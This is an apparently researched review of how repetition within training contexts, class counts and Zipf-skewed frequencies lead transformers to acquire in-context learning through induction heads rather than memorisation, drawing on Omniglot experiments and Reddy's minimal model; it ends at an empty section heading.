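# Burstiness and Within-Context Repetition as Triggers for In-Context Learning

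## In-context learning, in-weights learning and repetition within a context

In-context learning is a neural network's ability to answer a query from examples in its current input, without any change to its weights. For example, a large language model given a few English sentences with their French translations, followed by another English sentence, will usually continue in French. Plain next-word training is not designed to produce this ability, so researchers have looked for its source in the training data. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) found that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, tended to acquire the ability when the same class of item appeared several times within one training sequence, and tended to memorise when the data were uniformly shuffled. Data in which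 items cluster like this are called "bursty", a term from the statistics of events and of language.

In this literature, memorising is called in-weights learning, which means that the network stores an association in its weights during training and later uses it to answer. Suppose a network trains on sequences of animal names and numbers in which "fox" always goes with 7, and then receives "fox 7, owl 3, fox ?". It can reach the right answer, 7, either by recalling the pair from training or by finding the earlier "fox" in the input and copying the number beside it, so a correct answer doesn't show which method it used. Two altered inputs separate the methods. With "fox 1, owl 0, fox ?", the network can get 1 only from the context. With "owl 3, hen 5, fox ?", there is no earlier "fox" to copy from, so it can get 7 only from a stored association. Chan and colleagues tested their networks on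 both kinds of input.

In-context and in-weights learning can lead to different predictions in running text. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the name "Alan". In computer science books, "Turing" usually follows it, so an association stored in the weights predicts "Turing". In a document about the mathematician Alan Baker, the correct next word is "Baker", which a model can get from the context after the first mention.

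Some authors use "in-context learning" more loosely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) counts any improvement in prediction that comes from having more text to go on. Its score is the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A network could score well by picking up a document's topic or style, without copying from examples, so a result under one definition does not necessarily hold under the other.

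### How an induction head works

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or, in some experiments, whole images) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes query, key and value vectors at every position. To update a position, it compares that position's query with the keys there and at all earlier positions, and converts the match scores into weights that add up to 1. It then adds the weighted sum of the value vectors to the position's existing vector. Before training, each of T positions gets a weight of about 1/T. Training can concentrate the weights on a few positions, which researchers call sparse attention. Heads within a layer run in parallel, and each layer operates on the output of the previous one.

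An induction head continues the sequence "A B … A" with B, where A and B are any two tokens and the dots are any amount of other material. Olsson and colleagues describe the circuit in small models as two attention heads in different layers.

The previous-token head is in the earlier layer. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies that token into the current vector. The vector at the position of B then encodes both the current token, B, and the token before it, A.

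The matching step happens in the later layer. At the final position the second head builds its query vector from the current token, A. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote. The best match is therefore the position whose stored predecessor is A, which is the position of B, and the head puts most of its attention there. (The earlier A is a poor match, since its own predecessor was something else.)

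The head then copies the value vector from the matched position to the final position. This vector encodes the identity of B, so the output layer raises the probability of B as the next token.

In experiments with labelled images, A is an image and B is its label, so the previous-token head writes each image into the position of the label that follows it. The procedure does not depend on which tokens A and B are, so it also works on pairs that never occurred in training.

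One layer is not enough in the standard design, because a head scores two positions using only the tokens at those positions, and the score needed here depends on a third token, the one before B. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by letting each position's key blend in the key of the position before it. One-layer models with that change acquired in-context learning, while ordinary one-layer models did not. This is good evidence that the obstacle was the head's lack of access to the preceding token.

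To find induction heads in a trained model, researchers feed it a string of random tokens twice. Because the tokens are random, associations stored in the weights can't help the model predict them. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses strings of 50 tokens.

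It is less certain how much in-context learning in large models depends on such heads. Olsson and colleagues removed heads from small models and found that the ability weakened, but for large models they had mostly correlations, plus some cases in which a head that copied random strings also matched words across languages. Aoyama and colleagues cite later work by Yin and Steinhardt, who attribute learning from a few worked examples to a different set of heads.

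The induction circuit also has more parts than a memorised association. Musat and colleagues analysed a two-layer network with one head per layer and found that its learning concentrated on four directions in weight space. Three of them are the parts just described: attention to the previous token, the match, and the read-out of the copied token. The fourth maps a token directly to its usual partner, such as "Alan" to "Turing", and is a complete in-weights solution on its own.

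### Bursts of words in ordinary text

An induction head is useful only if tokens recur within the same input. In natural text, they recur far more often than they would by chance. Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, measured this in stories from the Associated Press newswire. The surname Noriega appeared in a story with probability p of about 0.006. If mentions were independent, the probability of two in one story would be p², or 36 in a million. Church estimated the actual probability at about 0.75p, or 4,500 in a million.

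His method was to cut each story in half and ask how often a word from the first half came back in the second. These are some of his figures for 1990:

| Word | Second halves that contain it | Same, when the first half contains it | Same, when the first half does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristide | 0.06% | 90% | 0.02% |
| Noriega | 0.79% | 71% | 0.26% |
| Kennedy | 1.2% | 27% | 0.91% |
| except | 1.6% | 4.9% | 1.6% |
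| John | 6.8% | 18% | 5.9% |

"Aristide" is the rarest word in the table and the most likely to be repeated once it has appeared. "Kennedy" and "except" are about equally common but have quite different chances of being repeated. Across the vocabulary, Church found that a word's frequency strongly affected the chance of a first mention but hardly affected the chance of a second, which depended mainly on the word's content.

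*Beyond word frequency* (Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter, 2009) measured the gaps between successive uses of a word in about 200 million words from an online discussion group about evolution and creationism. If a word occurs at random, the share of gaps longer than τ words is exp(−μτ), where 1/μ is the average gap. Real words fit a stretched version of this formula, exp(−aτ^β), with β between 0 and 1. A β of 1 gives random spacing, and smaller values mean tighter clusters with longer gaps between them. "Theory" and "also" both occurred about once every 820 words, but β was 0.46 for "theory" and 0.85 for "also". Names and other words for particular things clustered most, and operators such as "hence" and "supposedly" clustered least. A word's type of meaning accounted for more of the variance (0.32) than its frequency did (0.26). *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) likewise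 reports that frequent words can have low burstiness and vice versa.

The discussion-group analysis covers only words that occurred more than 10,000 times, so Church's newswire figures are the better evidence for rare names. They are also the most relevant to neural networks, which read text through a context window of limited length. Chan and colleagues point out that rare items are disproportionately likely to occur several times within one window. A network has little opportunity to memorise a rare name because most documents never mention it, but it has repeated opportunities to copy the name in the few that do.

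### Measures of repetition

Experimenters have turned this property of text into a dial they can set, though they have not all built the same dial.

Chan and colleagues vary p(bursty), the fraction of training sequences that are bursty. Broadly, a sequence counts as bursty if the query's class appears at least once in its context. In their bursty sequences, the query's class appears exactly three times among the eight context examples, and a second class also appears three times so that the network cannot succeed by repeating the most common label. At p(bursty) = 0.9, nine in ten sequences follow this design and the rest are drawn at random. With 1,600 equally likely classes and eight context examples, roughly the sizes in their experiments, the query's class appears by chance in only about one random sequence in 200, so the network must almost always answer the random sequences from its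 weights.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, vary B, the number of times the relevant item occurs in one context. (This B is a count, unrelated to the token B in the induction pattern.) The relevant item always occurs at least once, so B = 1 means no repetition. One of their tasks is associative recall, in which the model sees key-value pairs and must then give the value of one key.

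Both groups call their quantity burstiness, so readers can easily mistake a result about one quantity for a result about the other. Suppose half the sequences in one dataset are bursty, with two relevant examples each, and the other half have none, while every sequence in a second dataset has exactly one. Both datasets average one relevant example per context, but a model can solve the second entirely by copying, while half the sequences in the first reward memorising.

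Neither measure fits ordinary text, where every token is to be predicted and none is marked as the query. Aoyama and colleagues therefore work with bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent tokens, and with two properties of their repetition. Frequency is how often pairs recur within a context, and reliability is how consistently a repeated token is followed by the same successor. The opening of *Harry Potter*, which Olsson and colleagues used as an illustration, contains both reliable and unreliable repetition. The phrase "The Dursleys" recurs, and a model predicted the end of that phrase much better once it had acquired induction heads. "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter", so copying the earlier successor gives the wrong prediction, and the same model did worse there than before.

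All of these are measures of within-context repetition. Zucchet and colleagues compare it with cross-sample repetition, in which the same item recurs across many training sequences. A name can appear ten times in a corpus through ten mentions in one document or one mention in each of ten documents. The model has nine chances to look back and copy in the first case and none in the second, though each of the ten documents still trains the weights to store what goes with the name. A uniformly shuffled labelled dataset has a lot of cross-sample repetition because every class recurs throughout training, but a class almost never recurs within one context.

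The repeated item may also be identical to the earlier one or only belong to the same class. Two people's drawings of the same letter, for example, share a class but are different images. An item in the context that is identical to the query is an exact copy. The distinction mostly disappears with text tokens, because each occurrence of a token enters the network in the same way.

### Plateaus and abrupt transitions

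A training curve plots a network's loss against the amount of training. The loss usually falls steeply and then gradually levels off. In networks that acquire induction heads, the loss often hardly moves for a stretch, called the plateau, and then drops suddenly. Researchers call the sudden appearance of an ability "emergence", and here it happens during training, in a network of fixed size.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a network on sequences that each showed two labelled images and then a query image from one of the two classes. The labels were assigned at random for each sequence from a set of five, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The network soon plateaued at 50% accuracy, with a loss of log 2 (about 0.69). It had learned that the answer was one of the two labels in the context and gave them roughly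 equal probability. Then, as induction heads formed, the loss fell almost to zero and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The network also did well on image classes it had never seen.

So a model can make a good deal of progress during a plateau. Singh and colleagues held chosen internal activations at fixed values throughout training to see how each piece of the circuit developed when the others were already in place. They identified three pieces that grew smoothly, and traced the apparent jump to the interaction between them. The delay probably occurs because a previous-token head does little to reduce the loss until a later head uses its output, and the later head has nothing to match until that output exists. Zucchet and colleagues connect plateaus with sparse attention more generally, and find that repetition shortens them.

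Something similar happens in language models. Olsson and colleagues saw their in-context learning score rise from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump that was absent in one-layer models. The timing varies across training runs. Aoyama and colleagues cite others in which the heads formed anywhere from 64 million to 2 billion tokens.

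The apparent timing of the jump depends a little on the measure. Aoyama and colleagues found that a model's accuracy at completing repeated pairs rose shortly after the other signs of induction heads appeared. Accuracy counts only top predictions, so a model can move the right token from 50,257th place to second and still score zero. The choice of measure cannot account for the transition itself, because Singh and colleagues recorded a drop in the loss, which also reflects partial improvement.

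## The 2022 Omniglot experiments that showed the effect

Chan and colleagues tested whether properties of the training data, as well as the design of the transformer, produce in-context learning. Natural text has many distinctive properties at once, so they built artificial datasets in which they could change one at a time. They used Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, each drawn by 20 different people. Each character counts as a class.

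Omniglot is a standard dataset for few-shot learning, in which a network must classify items from a new class after seeing only a few examples. Researchers usually train for this by giving the classes new labels in every sequence, so that the network has to get the labels from the context. Chan and colleagues instead gave each class a fixed number as its label throughout training. A network could therefore do the whole training task by memorising which number went with which character, without using the context.

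### The training sequences

Each sequence consists of eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query. The training loss depends only on how well the network predicts the query's label.

In the bursty sequences, the query's class and one other class appear three times each. In an example from Chan and colleagues' slides, the labels 821 and 216 appear three times each, and 45 and 579 once each. Because 821 and 216 are equally common, a network that only counts labels can be right just half the time. To do better, it has to identify which group of images the query resembles.

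The random sequences seldom contain a match for the query. With 1,600 equally likely classes, the chance that a particular context image shares the query's class is 1/1,600. The chance that at least one of the eight does is

1 − (1 − 1/1600)^8 ≈ 0.005,

or about 0.5%. A network trained only on such sequences can therefore hardly reduce its loss by learning to copy.

Adding bursty sequences makes copying useful. At p(bursty) = 0.9, copying is enough to answer about 90.05% of the training sequences (all of the bursty ones and 0.5% of the rest). Memorising is enough to answer all of them at any value of p(bursty). Because even very bursty data don't penalise memorising, any tendency towards copying must come from how training proceeds.

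The main network was a 12-layer transformer with about 830,000 parameters, which is tiny compared with language models. A small image-recognition network, trained from scratch along with the transformer, converted each drawing into a vector of 64 numbers. Training lasted 500,000 steps, and Chan and colleagues repeated most conditions three or five times.

### The two tests

The test of in-context learning uses characters that the network never saw in training. The context contains four images from each of two classes in random order, and the query is another image from one of the two. In each sequence, one class is randomly labeled 0 and the other 1. Chan and colleagues compare only the network's scores for 0 and 1, so chance is 1/2. A network that picked a label from the context at random would also get 1/2. To do better, it has to match the query to the images of the same class and use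 their label.

The test pairs new classes with labels the network saw in training, where 0 and 1 each belonged to some character. Chan and colleagues think this makes the test harder if anything, because the network has to override what it has learned about those labels. It also means they did not test whether a network could produce a label it had never seen.

The test of in-weights learning uses characters from training with their usual labels, but all nine images come from different classes, so the network cannot copy the answer from the context. It can choose any label from training, so chance accuracy is about 1/1,600.

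### Burstiness and the number of classes

In the first experiments, Chan and colleagues varied the fraction of training sequences that were bursty. As this fraction increased, accuracy rose on the in-context test and fell on the in-weights test.

Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, repeated the in-context part with 13 network designs at bursty fractions of 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. None of the designs learned from the context at 0, which is good evidence that uniformly shuffled data do not produce the ability. The designs differed in how much burstiness they needed. A Llama 2-style transformer already showed a strong tendency to use the context at 0.5, while a GPT-2-style one did so consistently only at 0.9. Lee and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how the two designs represent position, though they did not isolate this as the cause.

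The drop in in-weights accuracy is harder to interpret because it may partly reflect an unfamiliar test format. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Singh, Chan and colleagues point out that a network trained entirely on bursty sequences never gets a query without a matching example in its context until the test. When they made one of the context labels the correct answer, but still paired it with an image from another class, accuracy was higher than on the standard test. The networks had probably stored some of the image-label associations but had learned to find the answer among the context labels.

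Next, Chan and colleagues held the bursty fraction at 0.9 and increased the number of classes from 100 to 1,600. In-context accuracy rose and in-weights accuracy fell. The network with 1,600 classes was much slower to memorise even when they compared networks at equal numbers of exposures per class, so seeing each class less often does not fully explain the weaker memorising.

To go beyond the 1,623 characters in Omniglot, the researchers rotated each one into four positions and made mirror images, which gave them 12,800 classes. In-context learning improved again. This result is slightly harder to interpret than the others because some characters are symmetrical. A rotated "O" looks like the original but has a different label, and inconsistent labels encourage in-context learning for a separate reason, covered below.

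With 100 classes, a random sequence contains the query's class about 7.7% of the time, so copying can answer about 90.8% of the training sequences, compared with 90.05% for 1,600 classes. The 100-class network still ends up worse at copying, so the effect of the number of classes can't come from more opportunities to copy. The big difference is in memorising, since the 1,600-class network has 16 times as many associations to store.

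The main qualification is that burstiness produced in-context learning only when the dataset also had a large number of classes. Chan and colleagues say that both were necessary. A network trained on data in which nine out of ten sequences repeat the relevant class can still learn to memorise if there are few enough classes to make memorising easy.

Singh and colleagues compared two datasets of 256,000 image-label pairs, one with 12,800 classes of 20 images each and the other with 1,600 classes of 160 images each. The dataset with more classes produced stronger in-context learning, so adding more images of the same classes doesn't substitute for adding classes. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) and *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) both found that the number of classes also matters in much smaller networks trained on random vectors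 instead of images.

### Changing labels and varied images

In language, a word can have several meanings but usually keeps one of them within a document. Chan and colleagues imitated this by giving each character several possible labels. For each sequence, they chose one of a character's labels at random and used it every time the character appeared. The more labels each character had, the better the networks did on the in-context test.

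In this experiment, unlike the earlier ones, memorising the labels is not enough to predict the right one. If a character has four equally likely labels, a network that has memorised all four will still be right only a quarter of the time. A bursty context shows which label applies, so copying from it is the better strategy on those sequences. This makes the result less surprising than the effect of burstiness under fixed labels.

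The researchers also varied how much the images within a class differed. In the simplest condition, every class had a single image, which was identical each time it appeared. In the intermediate conditions, they added fresh random noise to that image each time. In the hardest condition, they used all 20 drawings in each class. In-context learning tended to increase with the variation, while in-weights learning decreased.

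Chan and colleagues had not expected this, because varied drawings make matching harder. The network has to recognise two people's versions of a character as the same character. Their explanation is that the variation hampers memorising even more. However, in the comparison of equal-sized datasets, Singh and colleagues found that 160 images per class gave weaker in-context learning than 20. The recipe has also failed on images harder than handwritten characters.

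### Skewed class frequencies

In all the experiments so far, every class was equally common, and no network was good at both tests. Large language models plainly do both, since they know many facts and can also pick up new ones from a prompt. Chan and colleagues suspected that uneven frequencies were the missing ingredient. Words roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the probability of the item with frequency rank x is proportional to 1/x^α. The exponent α sets the amount of skew, and α = 0 makes all items equally likely. For 12,800 classes, the number they used here, the formula gives these shares:

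| Zipf exponent α | Most common class | Ten most common classes together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008% | 0.08% |
| 1 | 10% | 29% |
| 2 | 61% | 94% |
| 3 | 83% | 99.6% |

The experimenters kept the bursty fraction at 0.9 and tested in-weights learning separately on the ten most common classes and on all the others. With no skew, the networks learned from the context and memorised nothing. As the skew increased, in-context learning disappeared and the networks memorised the common classes, but at an exponent of 1 they did both well. At an exponent of 3, they did less well on the ten common classes because training had concentrated on only two or three of them. The networks never memorised the rarer classes at any exponent.

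The share of draws that come from rare classes, shown in the table, probably explains this. At an exponent of 1, the top ten classes come up often enough to be worth memorising, but about 70% of draws are from the other 12,790, most of which come up too rarely for the network to memorise. The network can therefore store the common classes in its weights but still needs copying for the rare ones. At an exponent of 2, only 6% of draws are from outside the top ten, so copying is rarely needed.

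An exponent of about 1 also describes the word frequencies of natural languages. Chan and colleagues call this intriguing, but they warn that the best exponent may depend on the training regime. The match could be a coincidence, since they tested only a few exponents on one image task.

The combination of abilities was also less complete than it appears in the main figures. When Chan and colleagues scored the in-context test across all possible labels, not just 0 and 1, the networks trained at an exponent of 1 did relatively worse. They often gave a label that did not appear in the context. They could choose correctly between the two context labels but did not reliably draw their answer from the context.

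Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, reran this set-up and got the same ordering. Their transformer mostly learned from the context at an exponent of 0, memorised at 2, and did some of each at 1, though they describe both abilities at 1 as "suboptimal". They also found that data with the same burstiness and skew can lead to opposite results in networks of different sizes. A 12-layer transformer was better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning than a 4-layer one. Increasing the output of the image encoder from 64 numbers to 512 nearly eliminated in-context learning, even though a further layer reduced this to 64 again before it reached the transformer.

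### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, whereas attention gives a transformer direct access to every earlier item. Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with either a plain recurrent network or a long short-term memory network (LSTM), and trained both with 1,600 classes at p(bursty) = 0.9. They tried 15 combinations of training settings for each design at each of two depths. No recurrent network scored above chance on the in-context test.

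The transformers also did at least as well as the recurrent networks on the in-weights test. This rules out the idea that the recurrent networks were just as capable but had used their capacity for memorising. The models were only roughly matched in size. At 12 layers, the transformer had about 831,000 parameters and the LSTM about 628,000.

Lee and colleagues later obtained a different result. Across 1,512 training runs, each of their three recurrent designs had at least one successful run at bursty fractions of 0.9 and 1, and the gated recurrent unit also succeeded at 0.5. These successes were rare, and Lee and colleagues attributed them to lucky choices of settings, since the average recurrent run failed. Recurrent networks can therefore learn from the context on these data, but much less reliably than transformers. Standard attention isn't essential for reliability, since Mamba, a newer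 design without it, learned consistently at 0.9, as the GPT-2 type did.

### Preference and ability

Memorising and copying both give the correct answer on a bursty training sequence, so the training data do not determine which strategy a network should use when their answers differ. Chan and colleagues deliberately designed the task this way, and they describe what they measured as a "bias" towards one strategy or the other because neither strategy is wrong.

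A low score does not establish that a network lacks an ability. The network may have no working circuit for the strategy, or the other strategy may override that circuit's output. For example, a network could have memorised every label and still fail the in-weights test because it always copies a label from the context. The score also depends on which labels are counted. The networks trained with a Zipf exponent of 1 look like weak in-context learners when judged across all labels, but like strong ones when judged only on the choice between 0 and 1.

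Scoring only 0 and 1 can also hide a conflict between strategies. Chan and colleagues ran the in-context test on trained characters as well, replacing their usual labels with 0 and 1, and accuracy was slightly higher than on new characters. But if a character had the label 821 in training, the network might give 821 the highest score of all and still be marked correct, as long as it ranked the correct one of 0 and 1 above the other.

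Singh and colleagues tested this more directly by swapping the labels of two trained characters. If X was always 23 in training and Y was always 24, the context now shows X with 24 and Y with 23, and the query is X. A network that answers 24 is using the context, while one that answers 23 is using the label stored in its weights. Networks trained on 1,600 classes never followed the context more than half the time. Networks trained on 12,800 classes did for a while, then went back to the stored labels. So the number of classes affects whether a network will override memorised labels, as well as whether it can label new characters.

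Lee and colleagues' results for RetNet, another alternative to the standard transformer, show most clearly that a network's ability to learn from context differs from its tendency to do so. On tasks that a network could solve only from the context, such as associative recall, RetNet was among the best of the 13 designs. On the Omniglot task, where it could also memorise, it learned from the context in only 2 of 108 runs. The Omniglot scores alone would have seriously understated its ability. Researchers still use Chan and colleagues' two tests, but some now add a condition in which memorising does not help. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), for example, also trains networks with labels that vary between sequences.

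High scores on the in-context test are easier to interpret because the characters were new, so the networks cannot have memorised their labels. Chan and colleagues use this to argue against the view that language models only draw on examples from training and never really learn from a prompt. Their result shows that training with fixed labels can produce a procedure that works on new items. But the test requires only a narrow procedure. The network is given four examples of each of two classes and has to repeat one of two familiar labels, which is much simpler than learning a new task from a prompt.

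The original experiments also used only images. The group's released code, Google DeepMind's *Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, includes a version with plain symbols, but a note marks it as "relatively untested" and not used in the paper. Singh and colleagues came closer to text by replacing the drawings with word vectors from the LLaMA language models, grouped into classes of similar tokens. In-context learning was mild with 1,600 classes of ten tokens and stronger with 3,200 classes of five. With 3,200 classes, however, it depended on the network's random starting weights. It did not appear in at least one run, and it later faded in the runs where it did appear.

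## First explanation: repetition lets copying be learned before memorising

In the Omniglot experiments, bursty data favoured copying even though memorising still worked. One possible explanation is that a network learns to copy and to memorise at the same time but at different rates. Once either method gives the right answers, the loss is close to zero, so the other method stops improving. On this view, repetition within a context helps the network learn to copy faster, which makes it more likely to learn copying before memorising.

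This explanation comes from Reddy (2024), *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*. It relies on a version of the Omniglot task small enough for one person to analyse the trained network part by part.

### A smaller task and network

Reddy replaced the drawings with random vectors. Each of K classes has a centre μ, a list of 63 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/63. An item from the class is the centre plus some noise:

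x = (μ + εη) / √(1 + ε²)

Here η is a fresh random vector of the same kind as μ, and ε sets how much the members of a class differ. When ε is 0.1, its usual value, two items from one class have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so they are nearly identical. Items from different classes have a similarity near 0. The network therefore doesn't have to learn anything like handwriting recognition.

Each sequence has eight item-label pairs followed by a query. There are only 32 labels, so when K is 1,024, about 32 unrelated classes share each label, whereas in the Omniglot task every class had its own. Each sequence starts at a random place among 65 positions, which encourages the network to use relative positions, such as "the one before".

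The burstiness B is the number of times each class in the context appears. With eight pairs, B = 1 gives eight different classes, B = 2 gives four and B = 4 gives two. The query always belongs to one of these classes, so even B = 1 provides one relevant example. A separate parameter, p_B, sets the fraction of sequences built this way and is 1 in the main experiments. The last parameter is the Zipf exponent.

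The network has two attention layers with one head each, the minimum for a standard induction head. A three-layer classifier then converts the vector at the query's position into probabilities for the 32 labels. Reddy used three layers because the classifier needed at least that many to memorise every class, and he wanted memorising to be possible so that the network would not learn copying just because it had no alternative.

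The tests resemble the Omniglot ones, except that the in-context test scores the network on all 32 labels. A network that picks one of the eight context labels at random is therefore right 1/8 of the time, well above the chance level of 1/32.

### How the data shift the balance

Each parameter had much the same effect as its counterpart in the Omniglot experiments. Reddy varied one parameter at a time from a baseline of K = 1,024, B = 1, ε = 0.1 and equally common classes, with six runs per setting.

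| Change to the data | In-context learning | In-weights learning |
|---|---|---|
| More repetition (larger B) | rises | falls |
| More classes (larger K) | rises | falls |
| More variation within classes (larger ε) | rises | falls |
| Zipf exponent of 1 | strong | strong for common classes only |

So the effects don't depend on images, 12 layers or a large number of labels. A shortage of memory doesn't explain them either, because the same network memorised the classes perfectly when Reddy drew the contexts at random, which removes the benefit of copying. The network that copied at B = 1 could therefore have memorised the same classes.

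Another experiment tested whether one network can learn both to copy from the context and to memorise. Reddy mixed in sequences whose items came from new classes with randomly assigned labels, which a network can answer only from the context. Some of the other sequences had no relevant example and required memorising. A network therefore needed both abilities to reach zero loss, and it learned both, at least with 256 classes. The usual trade-off must therefore arise in training when one ability is enough.

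Every class in the context appears B times, so raising B from 1 to 4 cuts the number of classes from eight to two. The network gets more relevant examples and also has fewer wrong answers to choose from. The accuracy curves alone can't show how much each change contributes to the effect of B.

### The argument from learning rates

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much changing it would reduce the loss. With the loss used here, the upward push on the correct label's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. At the start p is about 1/32, so the push is about 0.97. When p reaches 0.99, the push is only 0.01. The push is equally small whether the network reached 0.99 by copying or by memorising, because both methods contribute to the same output and are trained on the same error.

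Whether the model copies or memorises then depends on which it learns first. A larger K slows memorising because there are more associations to store, and a larger ε slows it because the classes are harder to separate. Neither directly speeds up copying, but a larger B does, because each context contains more demonstrations.

The same argument explains the mixed result at a Zipf exponent of 1 by the order in which the network learns. The network memorises the common classes early, and errors on the rare ones keep training the copying method until it works. The errors then stop, so the network never memorises the rare classes. At lower exponents, copying appears only if K is large enough that the network memorises more slowly than it learns to copy.

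Reddy offered this as "one potential explanation". The final accuracies moved in the predicted directions, but this is weaker evidence than timing how long each method takes to learn separately and predicting which the network would learn first. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, later developed the idea into a quantitative theory for a one-layer network.

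### What happens when copying appears

If speed decides the outcome, it matters why copying takes as long as it does. Reddy studied this by adding the new-class sequences to the training data, because they make copying appear quickly and reliably. They made up 80% of the data in the run shown in most detail. The experiments therefore show how copying develops when it has a strong advantage, but are less informative about how it competes with memorising.

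Accuracy on the in-context test rose slowly at first, then jumped to nearly 100%. Before the jump, the first attention layer spread its attention evenly and the second had no clear pattern. Afterwards, the two layers showed the attention patterns of an induction head.

The slow rise needed another explanation, since there was no visible circuit to account for it. Reddy suspected that the network was learning to guess among the eight labels in the context, which would raise its accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. Four measures, each averaged over 1,000 test sequences, tracked the process:

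- how often the network predicts some label that appears in the context
- how much total attention the query pays to the eight labels
- how much attention a token pays to the one before it in the first layer
- how much attention the query pays to the correct label in the second layer

The first two rose during the slow phase, which confirmed the suspicion, and the last two rose at the jump. The order was very similar in all six runs. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues later saw the same kind of plateau.

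Guessing came before the induction head, but that doesn't establish that it helped the head to form. There were three possibilities. Guessing might lead the query to attend to the labels as a group, which might then lead to the induction head. Attention to the labels might help the head form whether or not guessing caused it. Or guessing might help the head form directly, without any change in attention to the labels.

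To separate these, Reddy built a simpler model that replaced the two attention layers with a mechanism that had only three adjustable numbers, and kept the same kind of trainable classifier. β₁ sets how strongly each position attends to the one before it. α sets how strongly the query attends to a position whose stored predecessor resembles the query. (This α is unrelated to the Zipf exponent, which is often written the same way.) β₂ adds attention from the query to all the labels equally. The simpler model went through the same sequence as the full network, though the jump came sooner and shortened the slow phase.

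Reddy then fixed β₂ at zero, so the query could no longer favour the labels as a group. The jump still occurred and the induction head formed in the same way. This rules out the first two possibilities for the small model, because both require this preference for labels. Reddy did not apply the same restriction to the full network.

The network can still guess without it. Evenly spread attention passes a blend of all eight labels to the classifier, which can learn to detect which labels are in the blend. To remove the benefit of guessing, Reddy reduced the total number of labels from 32 to eight and put all eight in every context, so that knowing which labels are present is useless. Only two of six runs of the small model learned to copy, and the other four drifted slowly to a poor solution. The full network was also unreliable when every context contained all the labels, and reliable when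 there were more labels than a context contained. Guessing therefore seems to help a great deal, although the two successful runs show that it isn't necessary.

The version with β₂ fixed at zero also reproduced all the effects of the data in the table above. Besides the classifier, it has two adjustable numbers, one for each half of the induction head. This result is probably the best evidence in the paper that an induction head and a classifier that can memorise are enough to produce the trade-off.

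### Three steps learned in sequence

Reddy then wrote down a formula for the loss that shows where the delay and the jump come from. It covers the case B = 1, with N pairs in the context and L labels in total:

loss = log(1 + (N − 1)exp(−z) + (L − N)exp(−z′))

z = ξ(exp(y) − 1) / (exp(y) + 2N)

z′ = ξ exp(y) / (exp(y) + 2N)

y = α exp(β₁) / (exp(β₁) + N)

The quantity ξ measures how well the classifier has learned to recognise labels, and y is the attention score that the query gives to the correct label. The margin z is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the context, and z′ is its lead over the labels that are absent. Logits are scores that a network converts into probabilities. Here they are nested, because β₁ affects y, which affects the second layer's attention, which in turn affects the classifier's output.

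Training starts with ξ, α and β₁ all at zero. With N = 8 and L = 32, the loss is log 32, or about 3.47. Its slope with respect to ξ is

−(L − N) / (L(2N + 1)) = −24/544 ≈ −0.044,

while its slopes with respect to α and β₁ are exactly zero. So only ξ can start to grow. As long as y is zero, z is zero too, and a larger ξ only lowers the probability of the 24 absent labels. The best the network can do is a loss of log 8, about 2.08, which is what it gets by guessing among the eight labels in the context. That is the slow phase.

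Once ξ is above zero, increasing α also reduces the loss, but only slightly at first. While β₁ is still zero, the formula has a label put only 1/9 of its attention on the item before it, so the label carries little information about that item for the query to match. The slope of the loss with respect to β₁ depends on α, so β₁ can grow only after α has grown. From then on, as either parameter grows, increasing the other reduces the loss more.

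With α = 6, a value picked for illustration, raising β₁ from 0 to 4 increases the query's attention to the correct label from about 11% to about 92%. This moderate change in the first layer takes the second layer from nearly useless to nearly perfect, and the loss drops suddenly.

The formula also explains the runs with only eight labels. When L equals N, the term for absent labels disappears and every slope at the starting point is zero. The starting point is then a saddle, and small random differences send training towards either copying or a poor solution.

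Reddy describes the formula as phenomenological, meaning it reproduces the network's behaviour but isn't derived from its equations. It leaves out the randomness of training and the noise from items in the context. It explains the delay and the jump better than it explains repetition, because it covers only B = 1. The slow phase might not be needed in language models that use the same vectors to read and predict tokens, since ξ could then be further along when training starts.

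Later work gives stronger support for the three-part structure. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training in a modified transformer stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the induction head appearing. They also found that the time until it appears grows with the square of the context length. Reddy's formula roughly fits this. At the start, attention is diluted by a factor of N + 1 in the first layer and 2N + 1 in the second, so the initial benefit of matching shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N². Longer contexts should therefore give memorising more time to finish before the induction head appears.

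### Evidence that each method affects the other's progress

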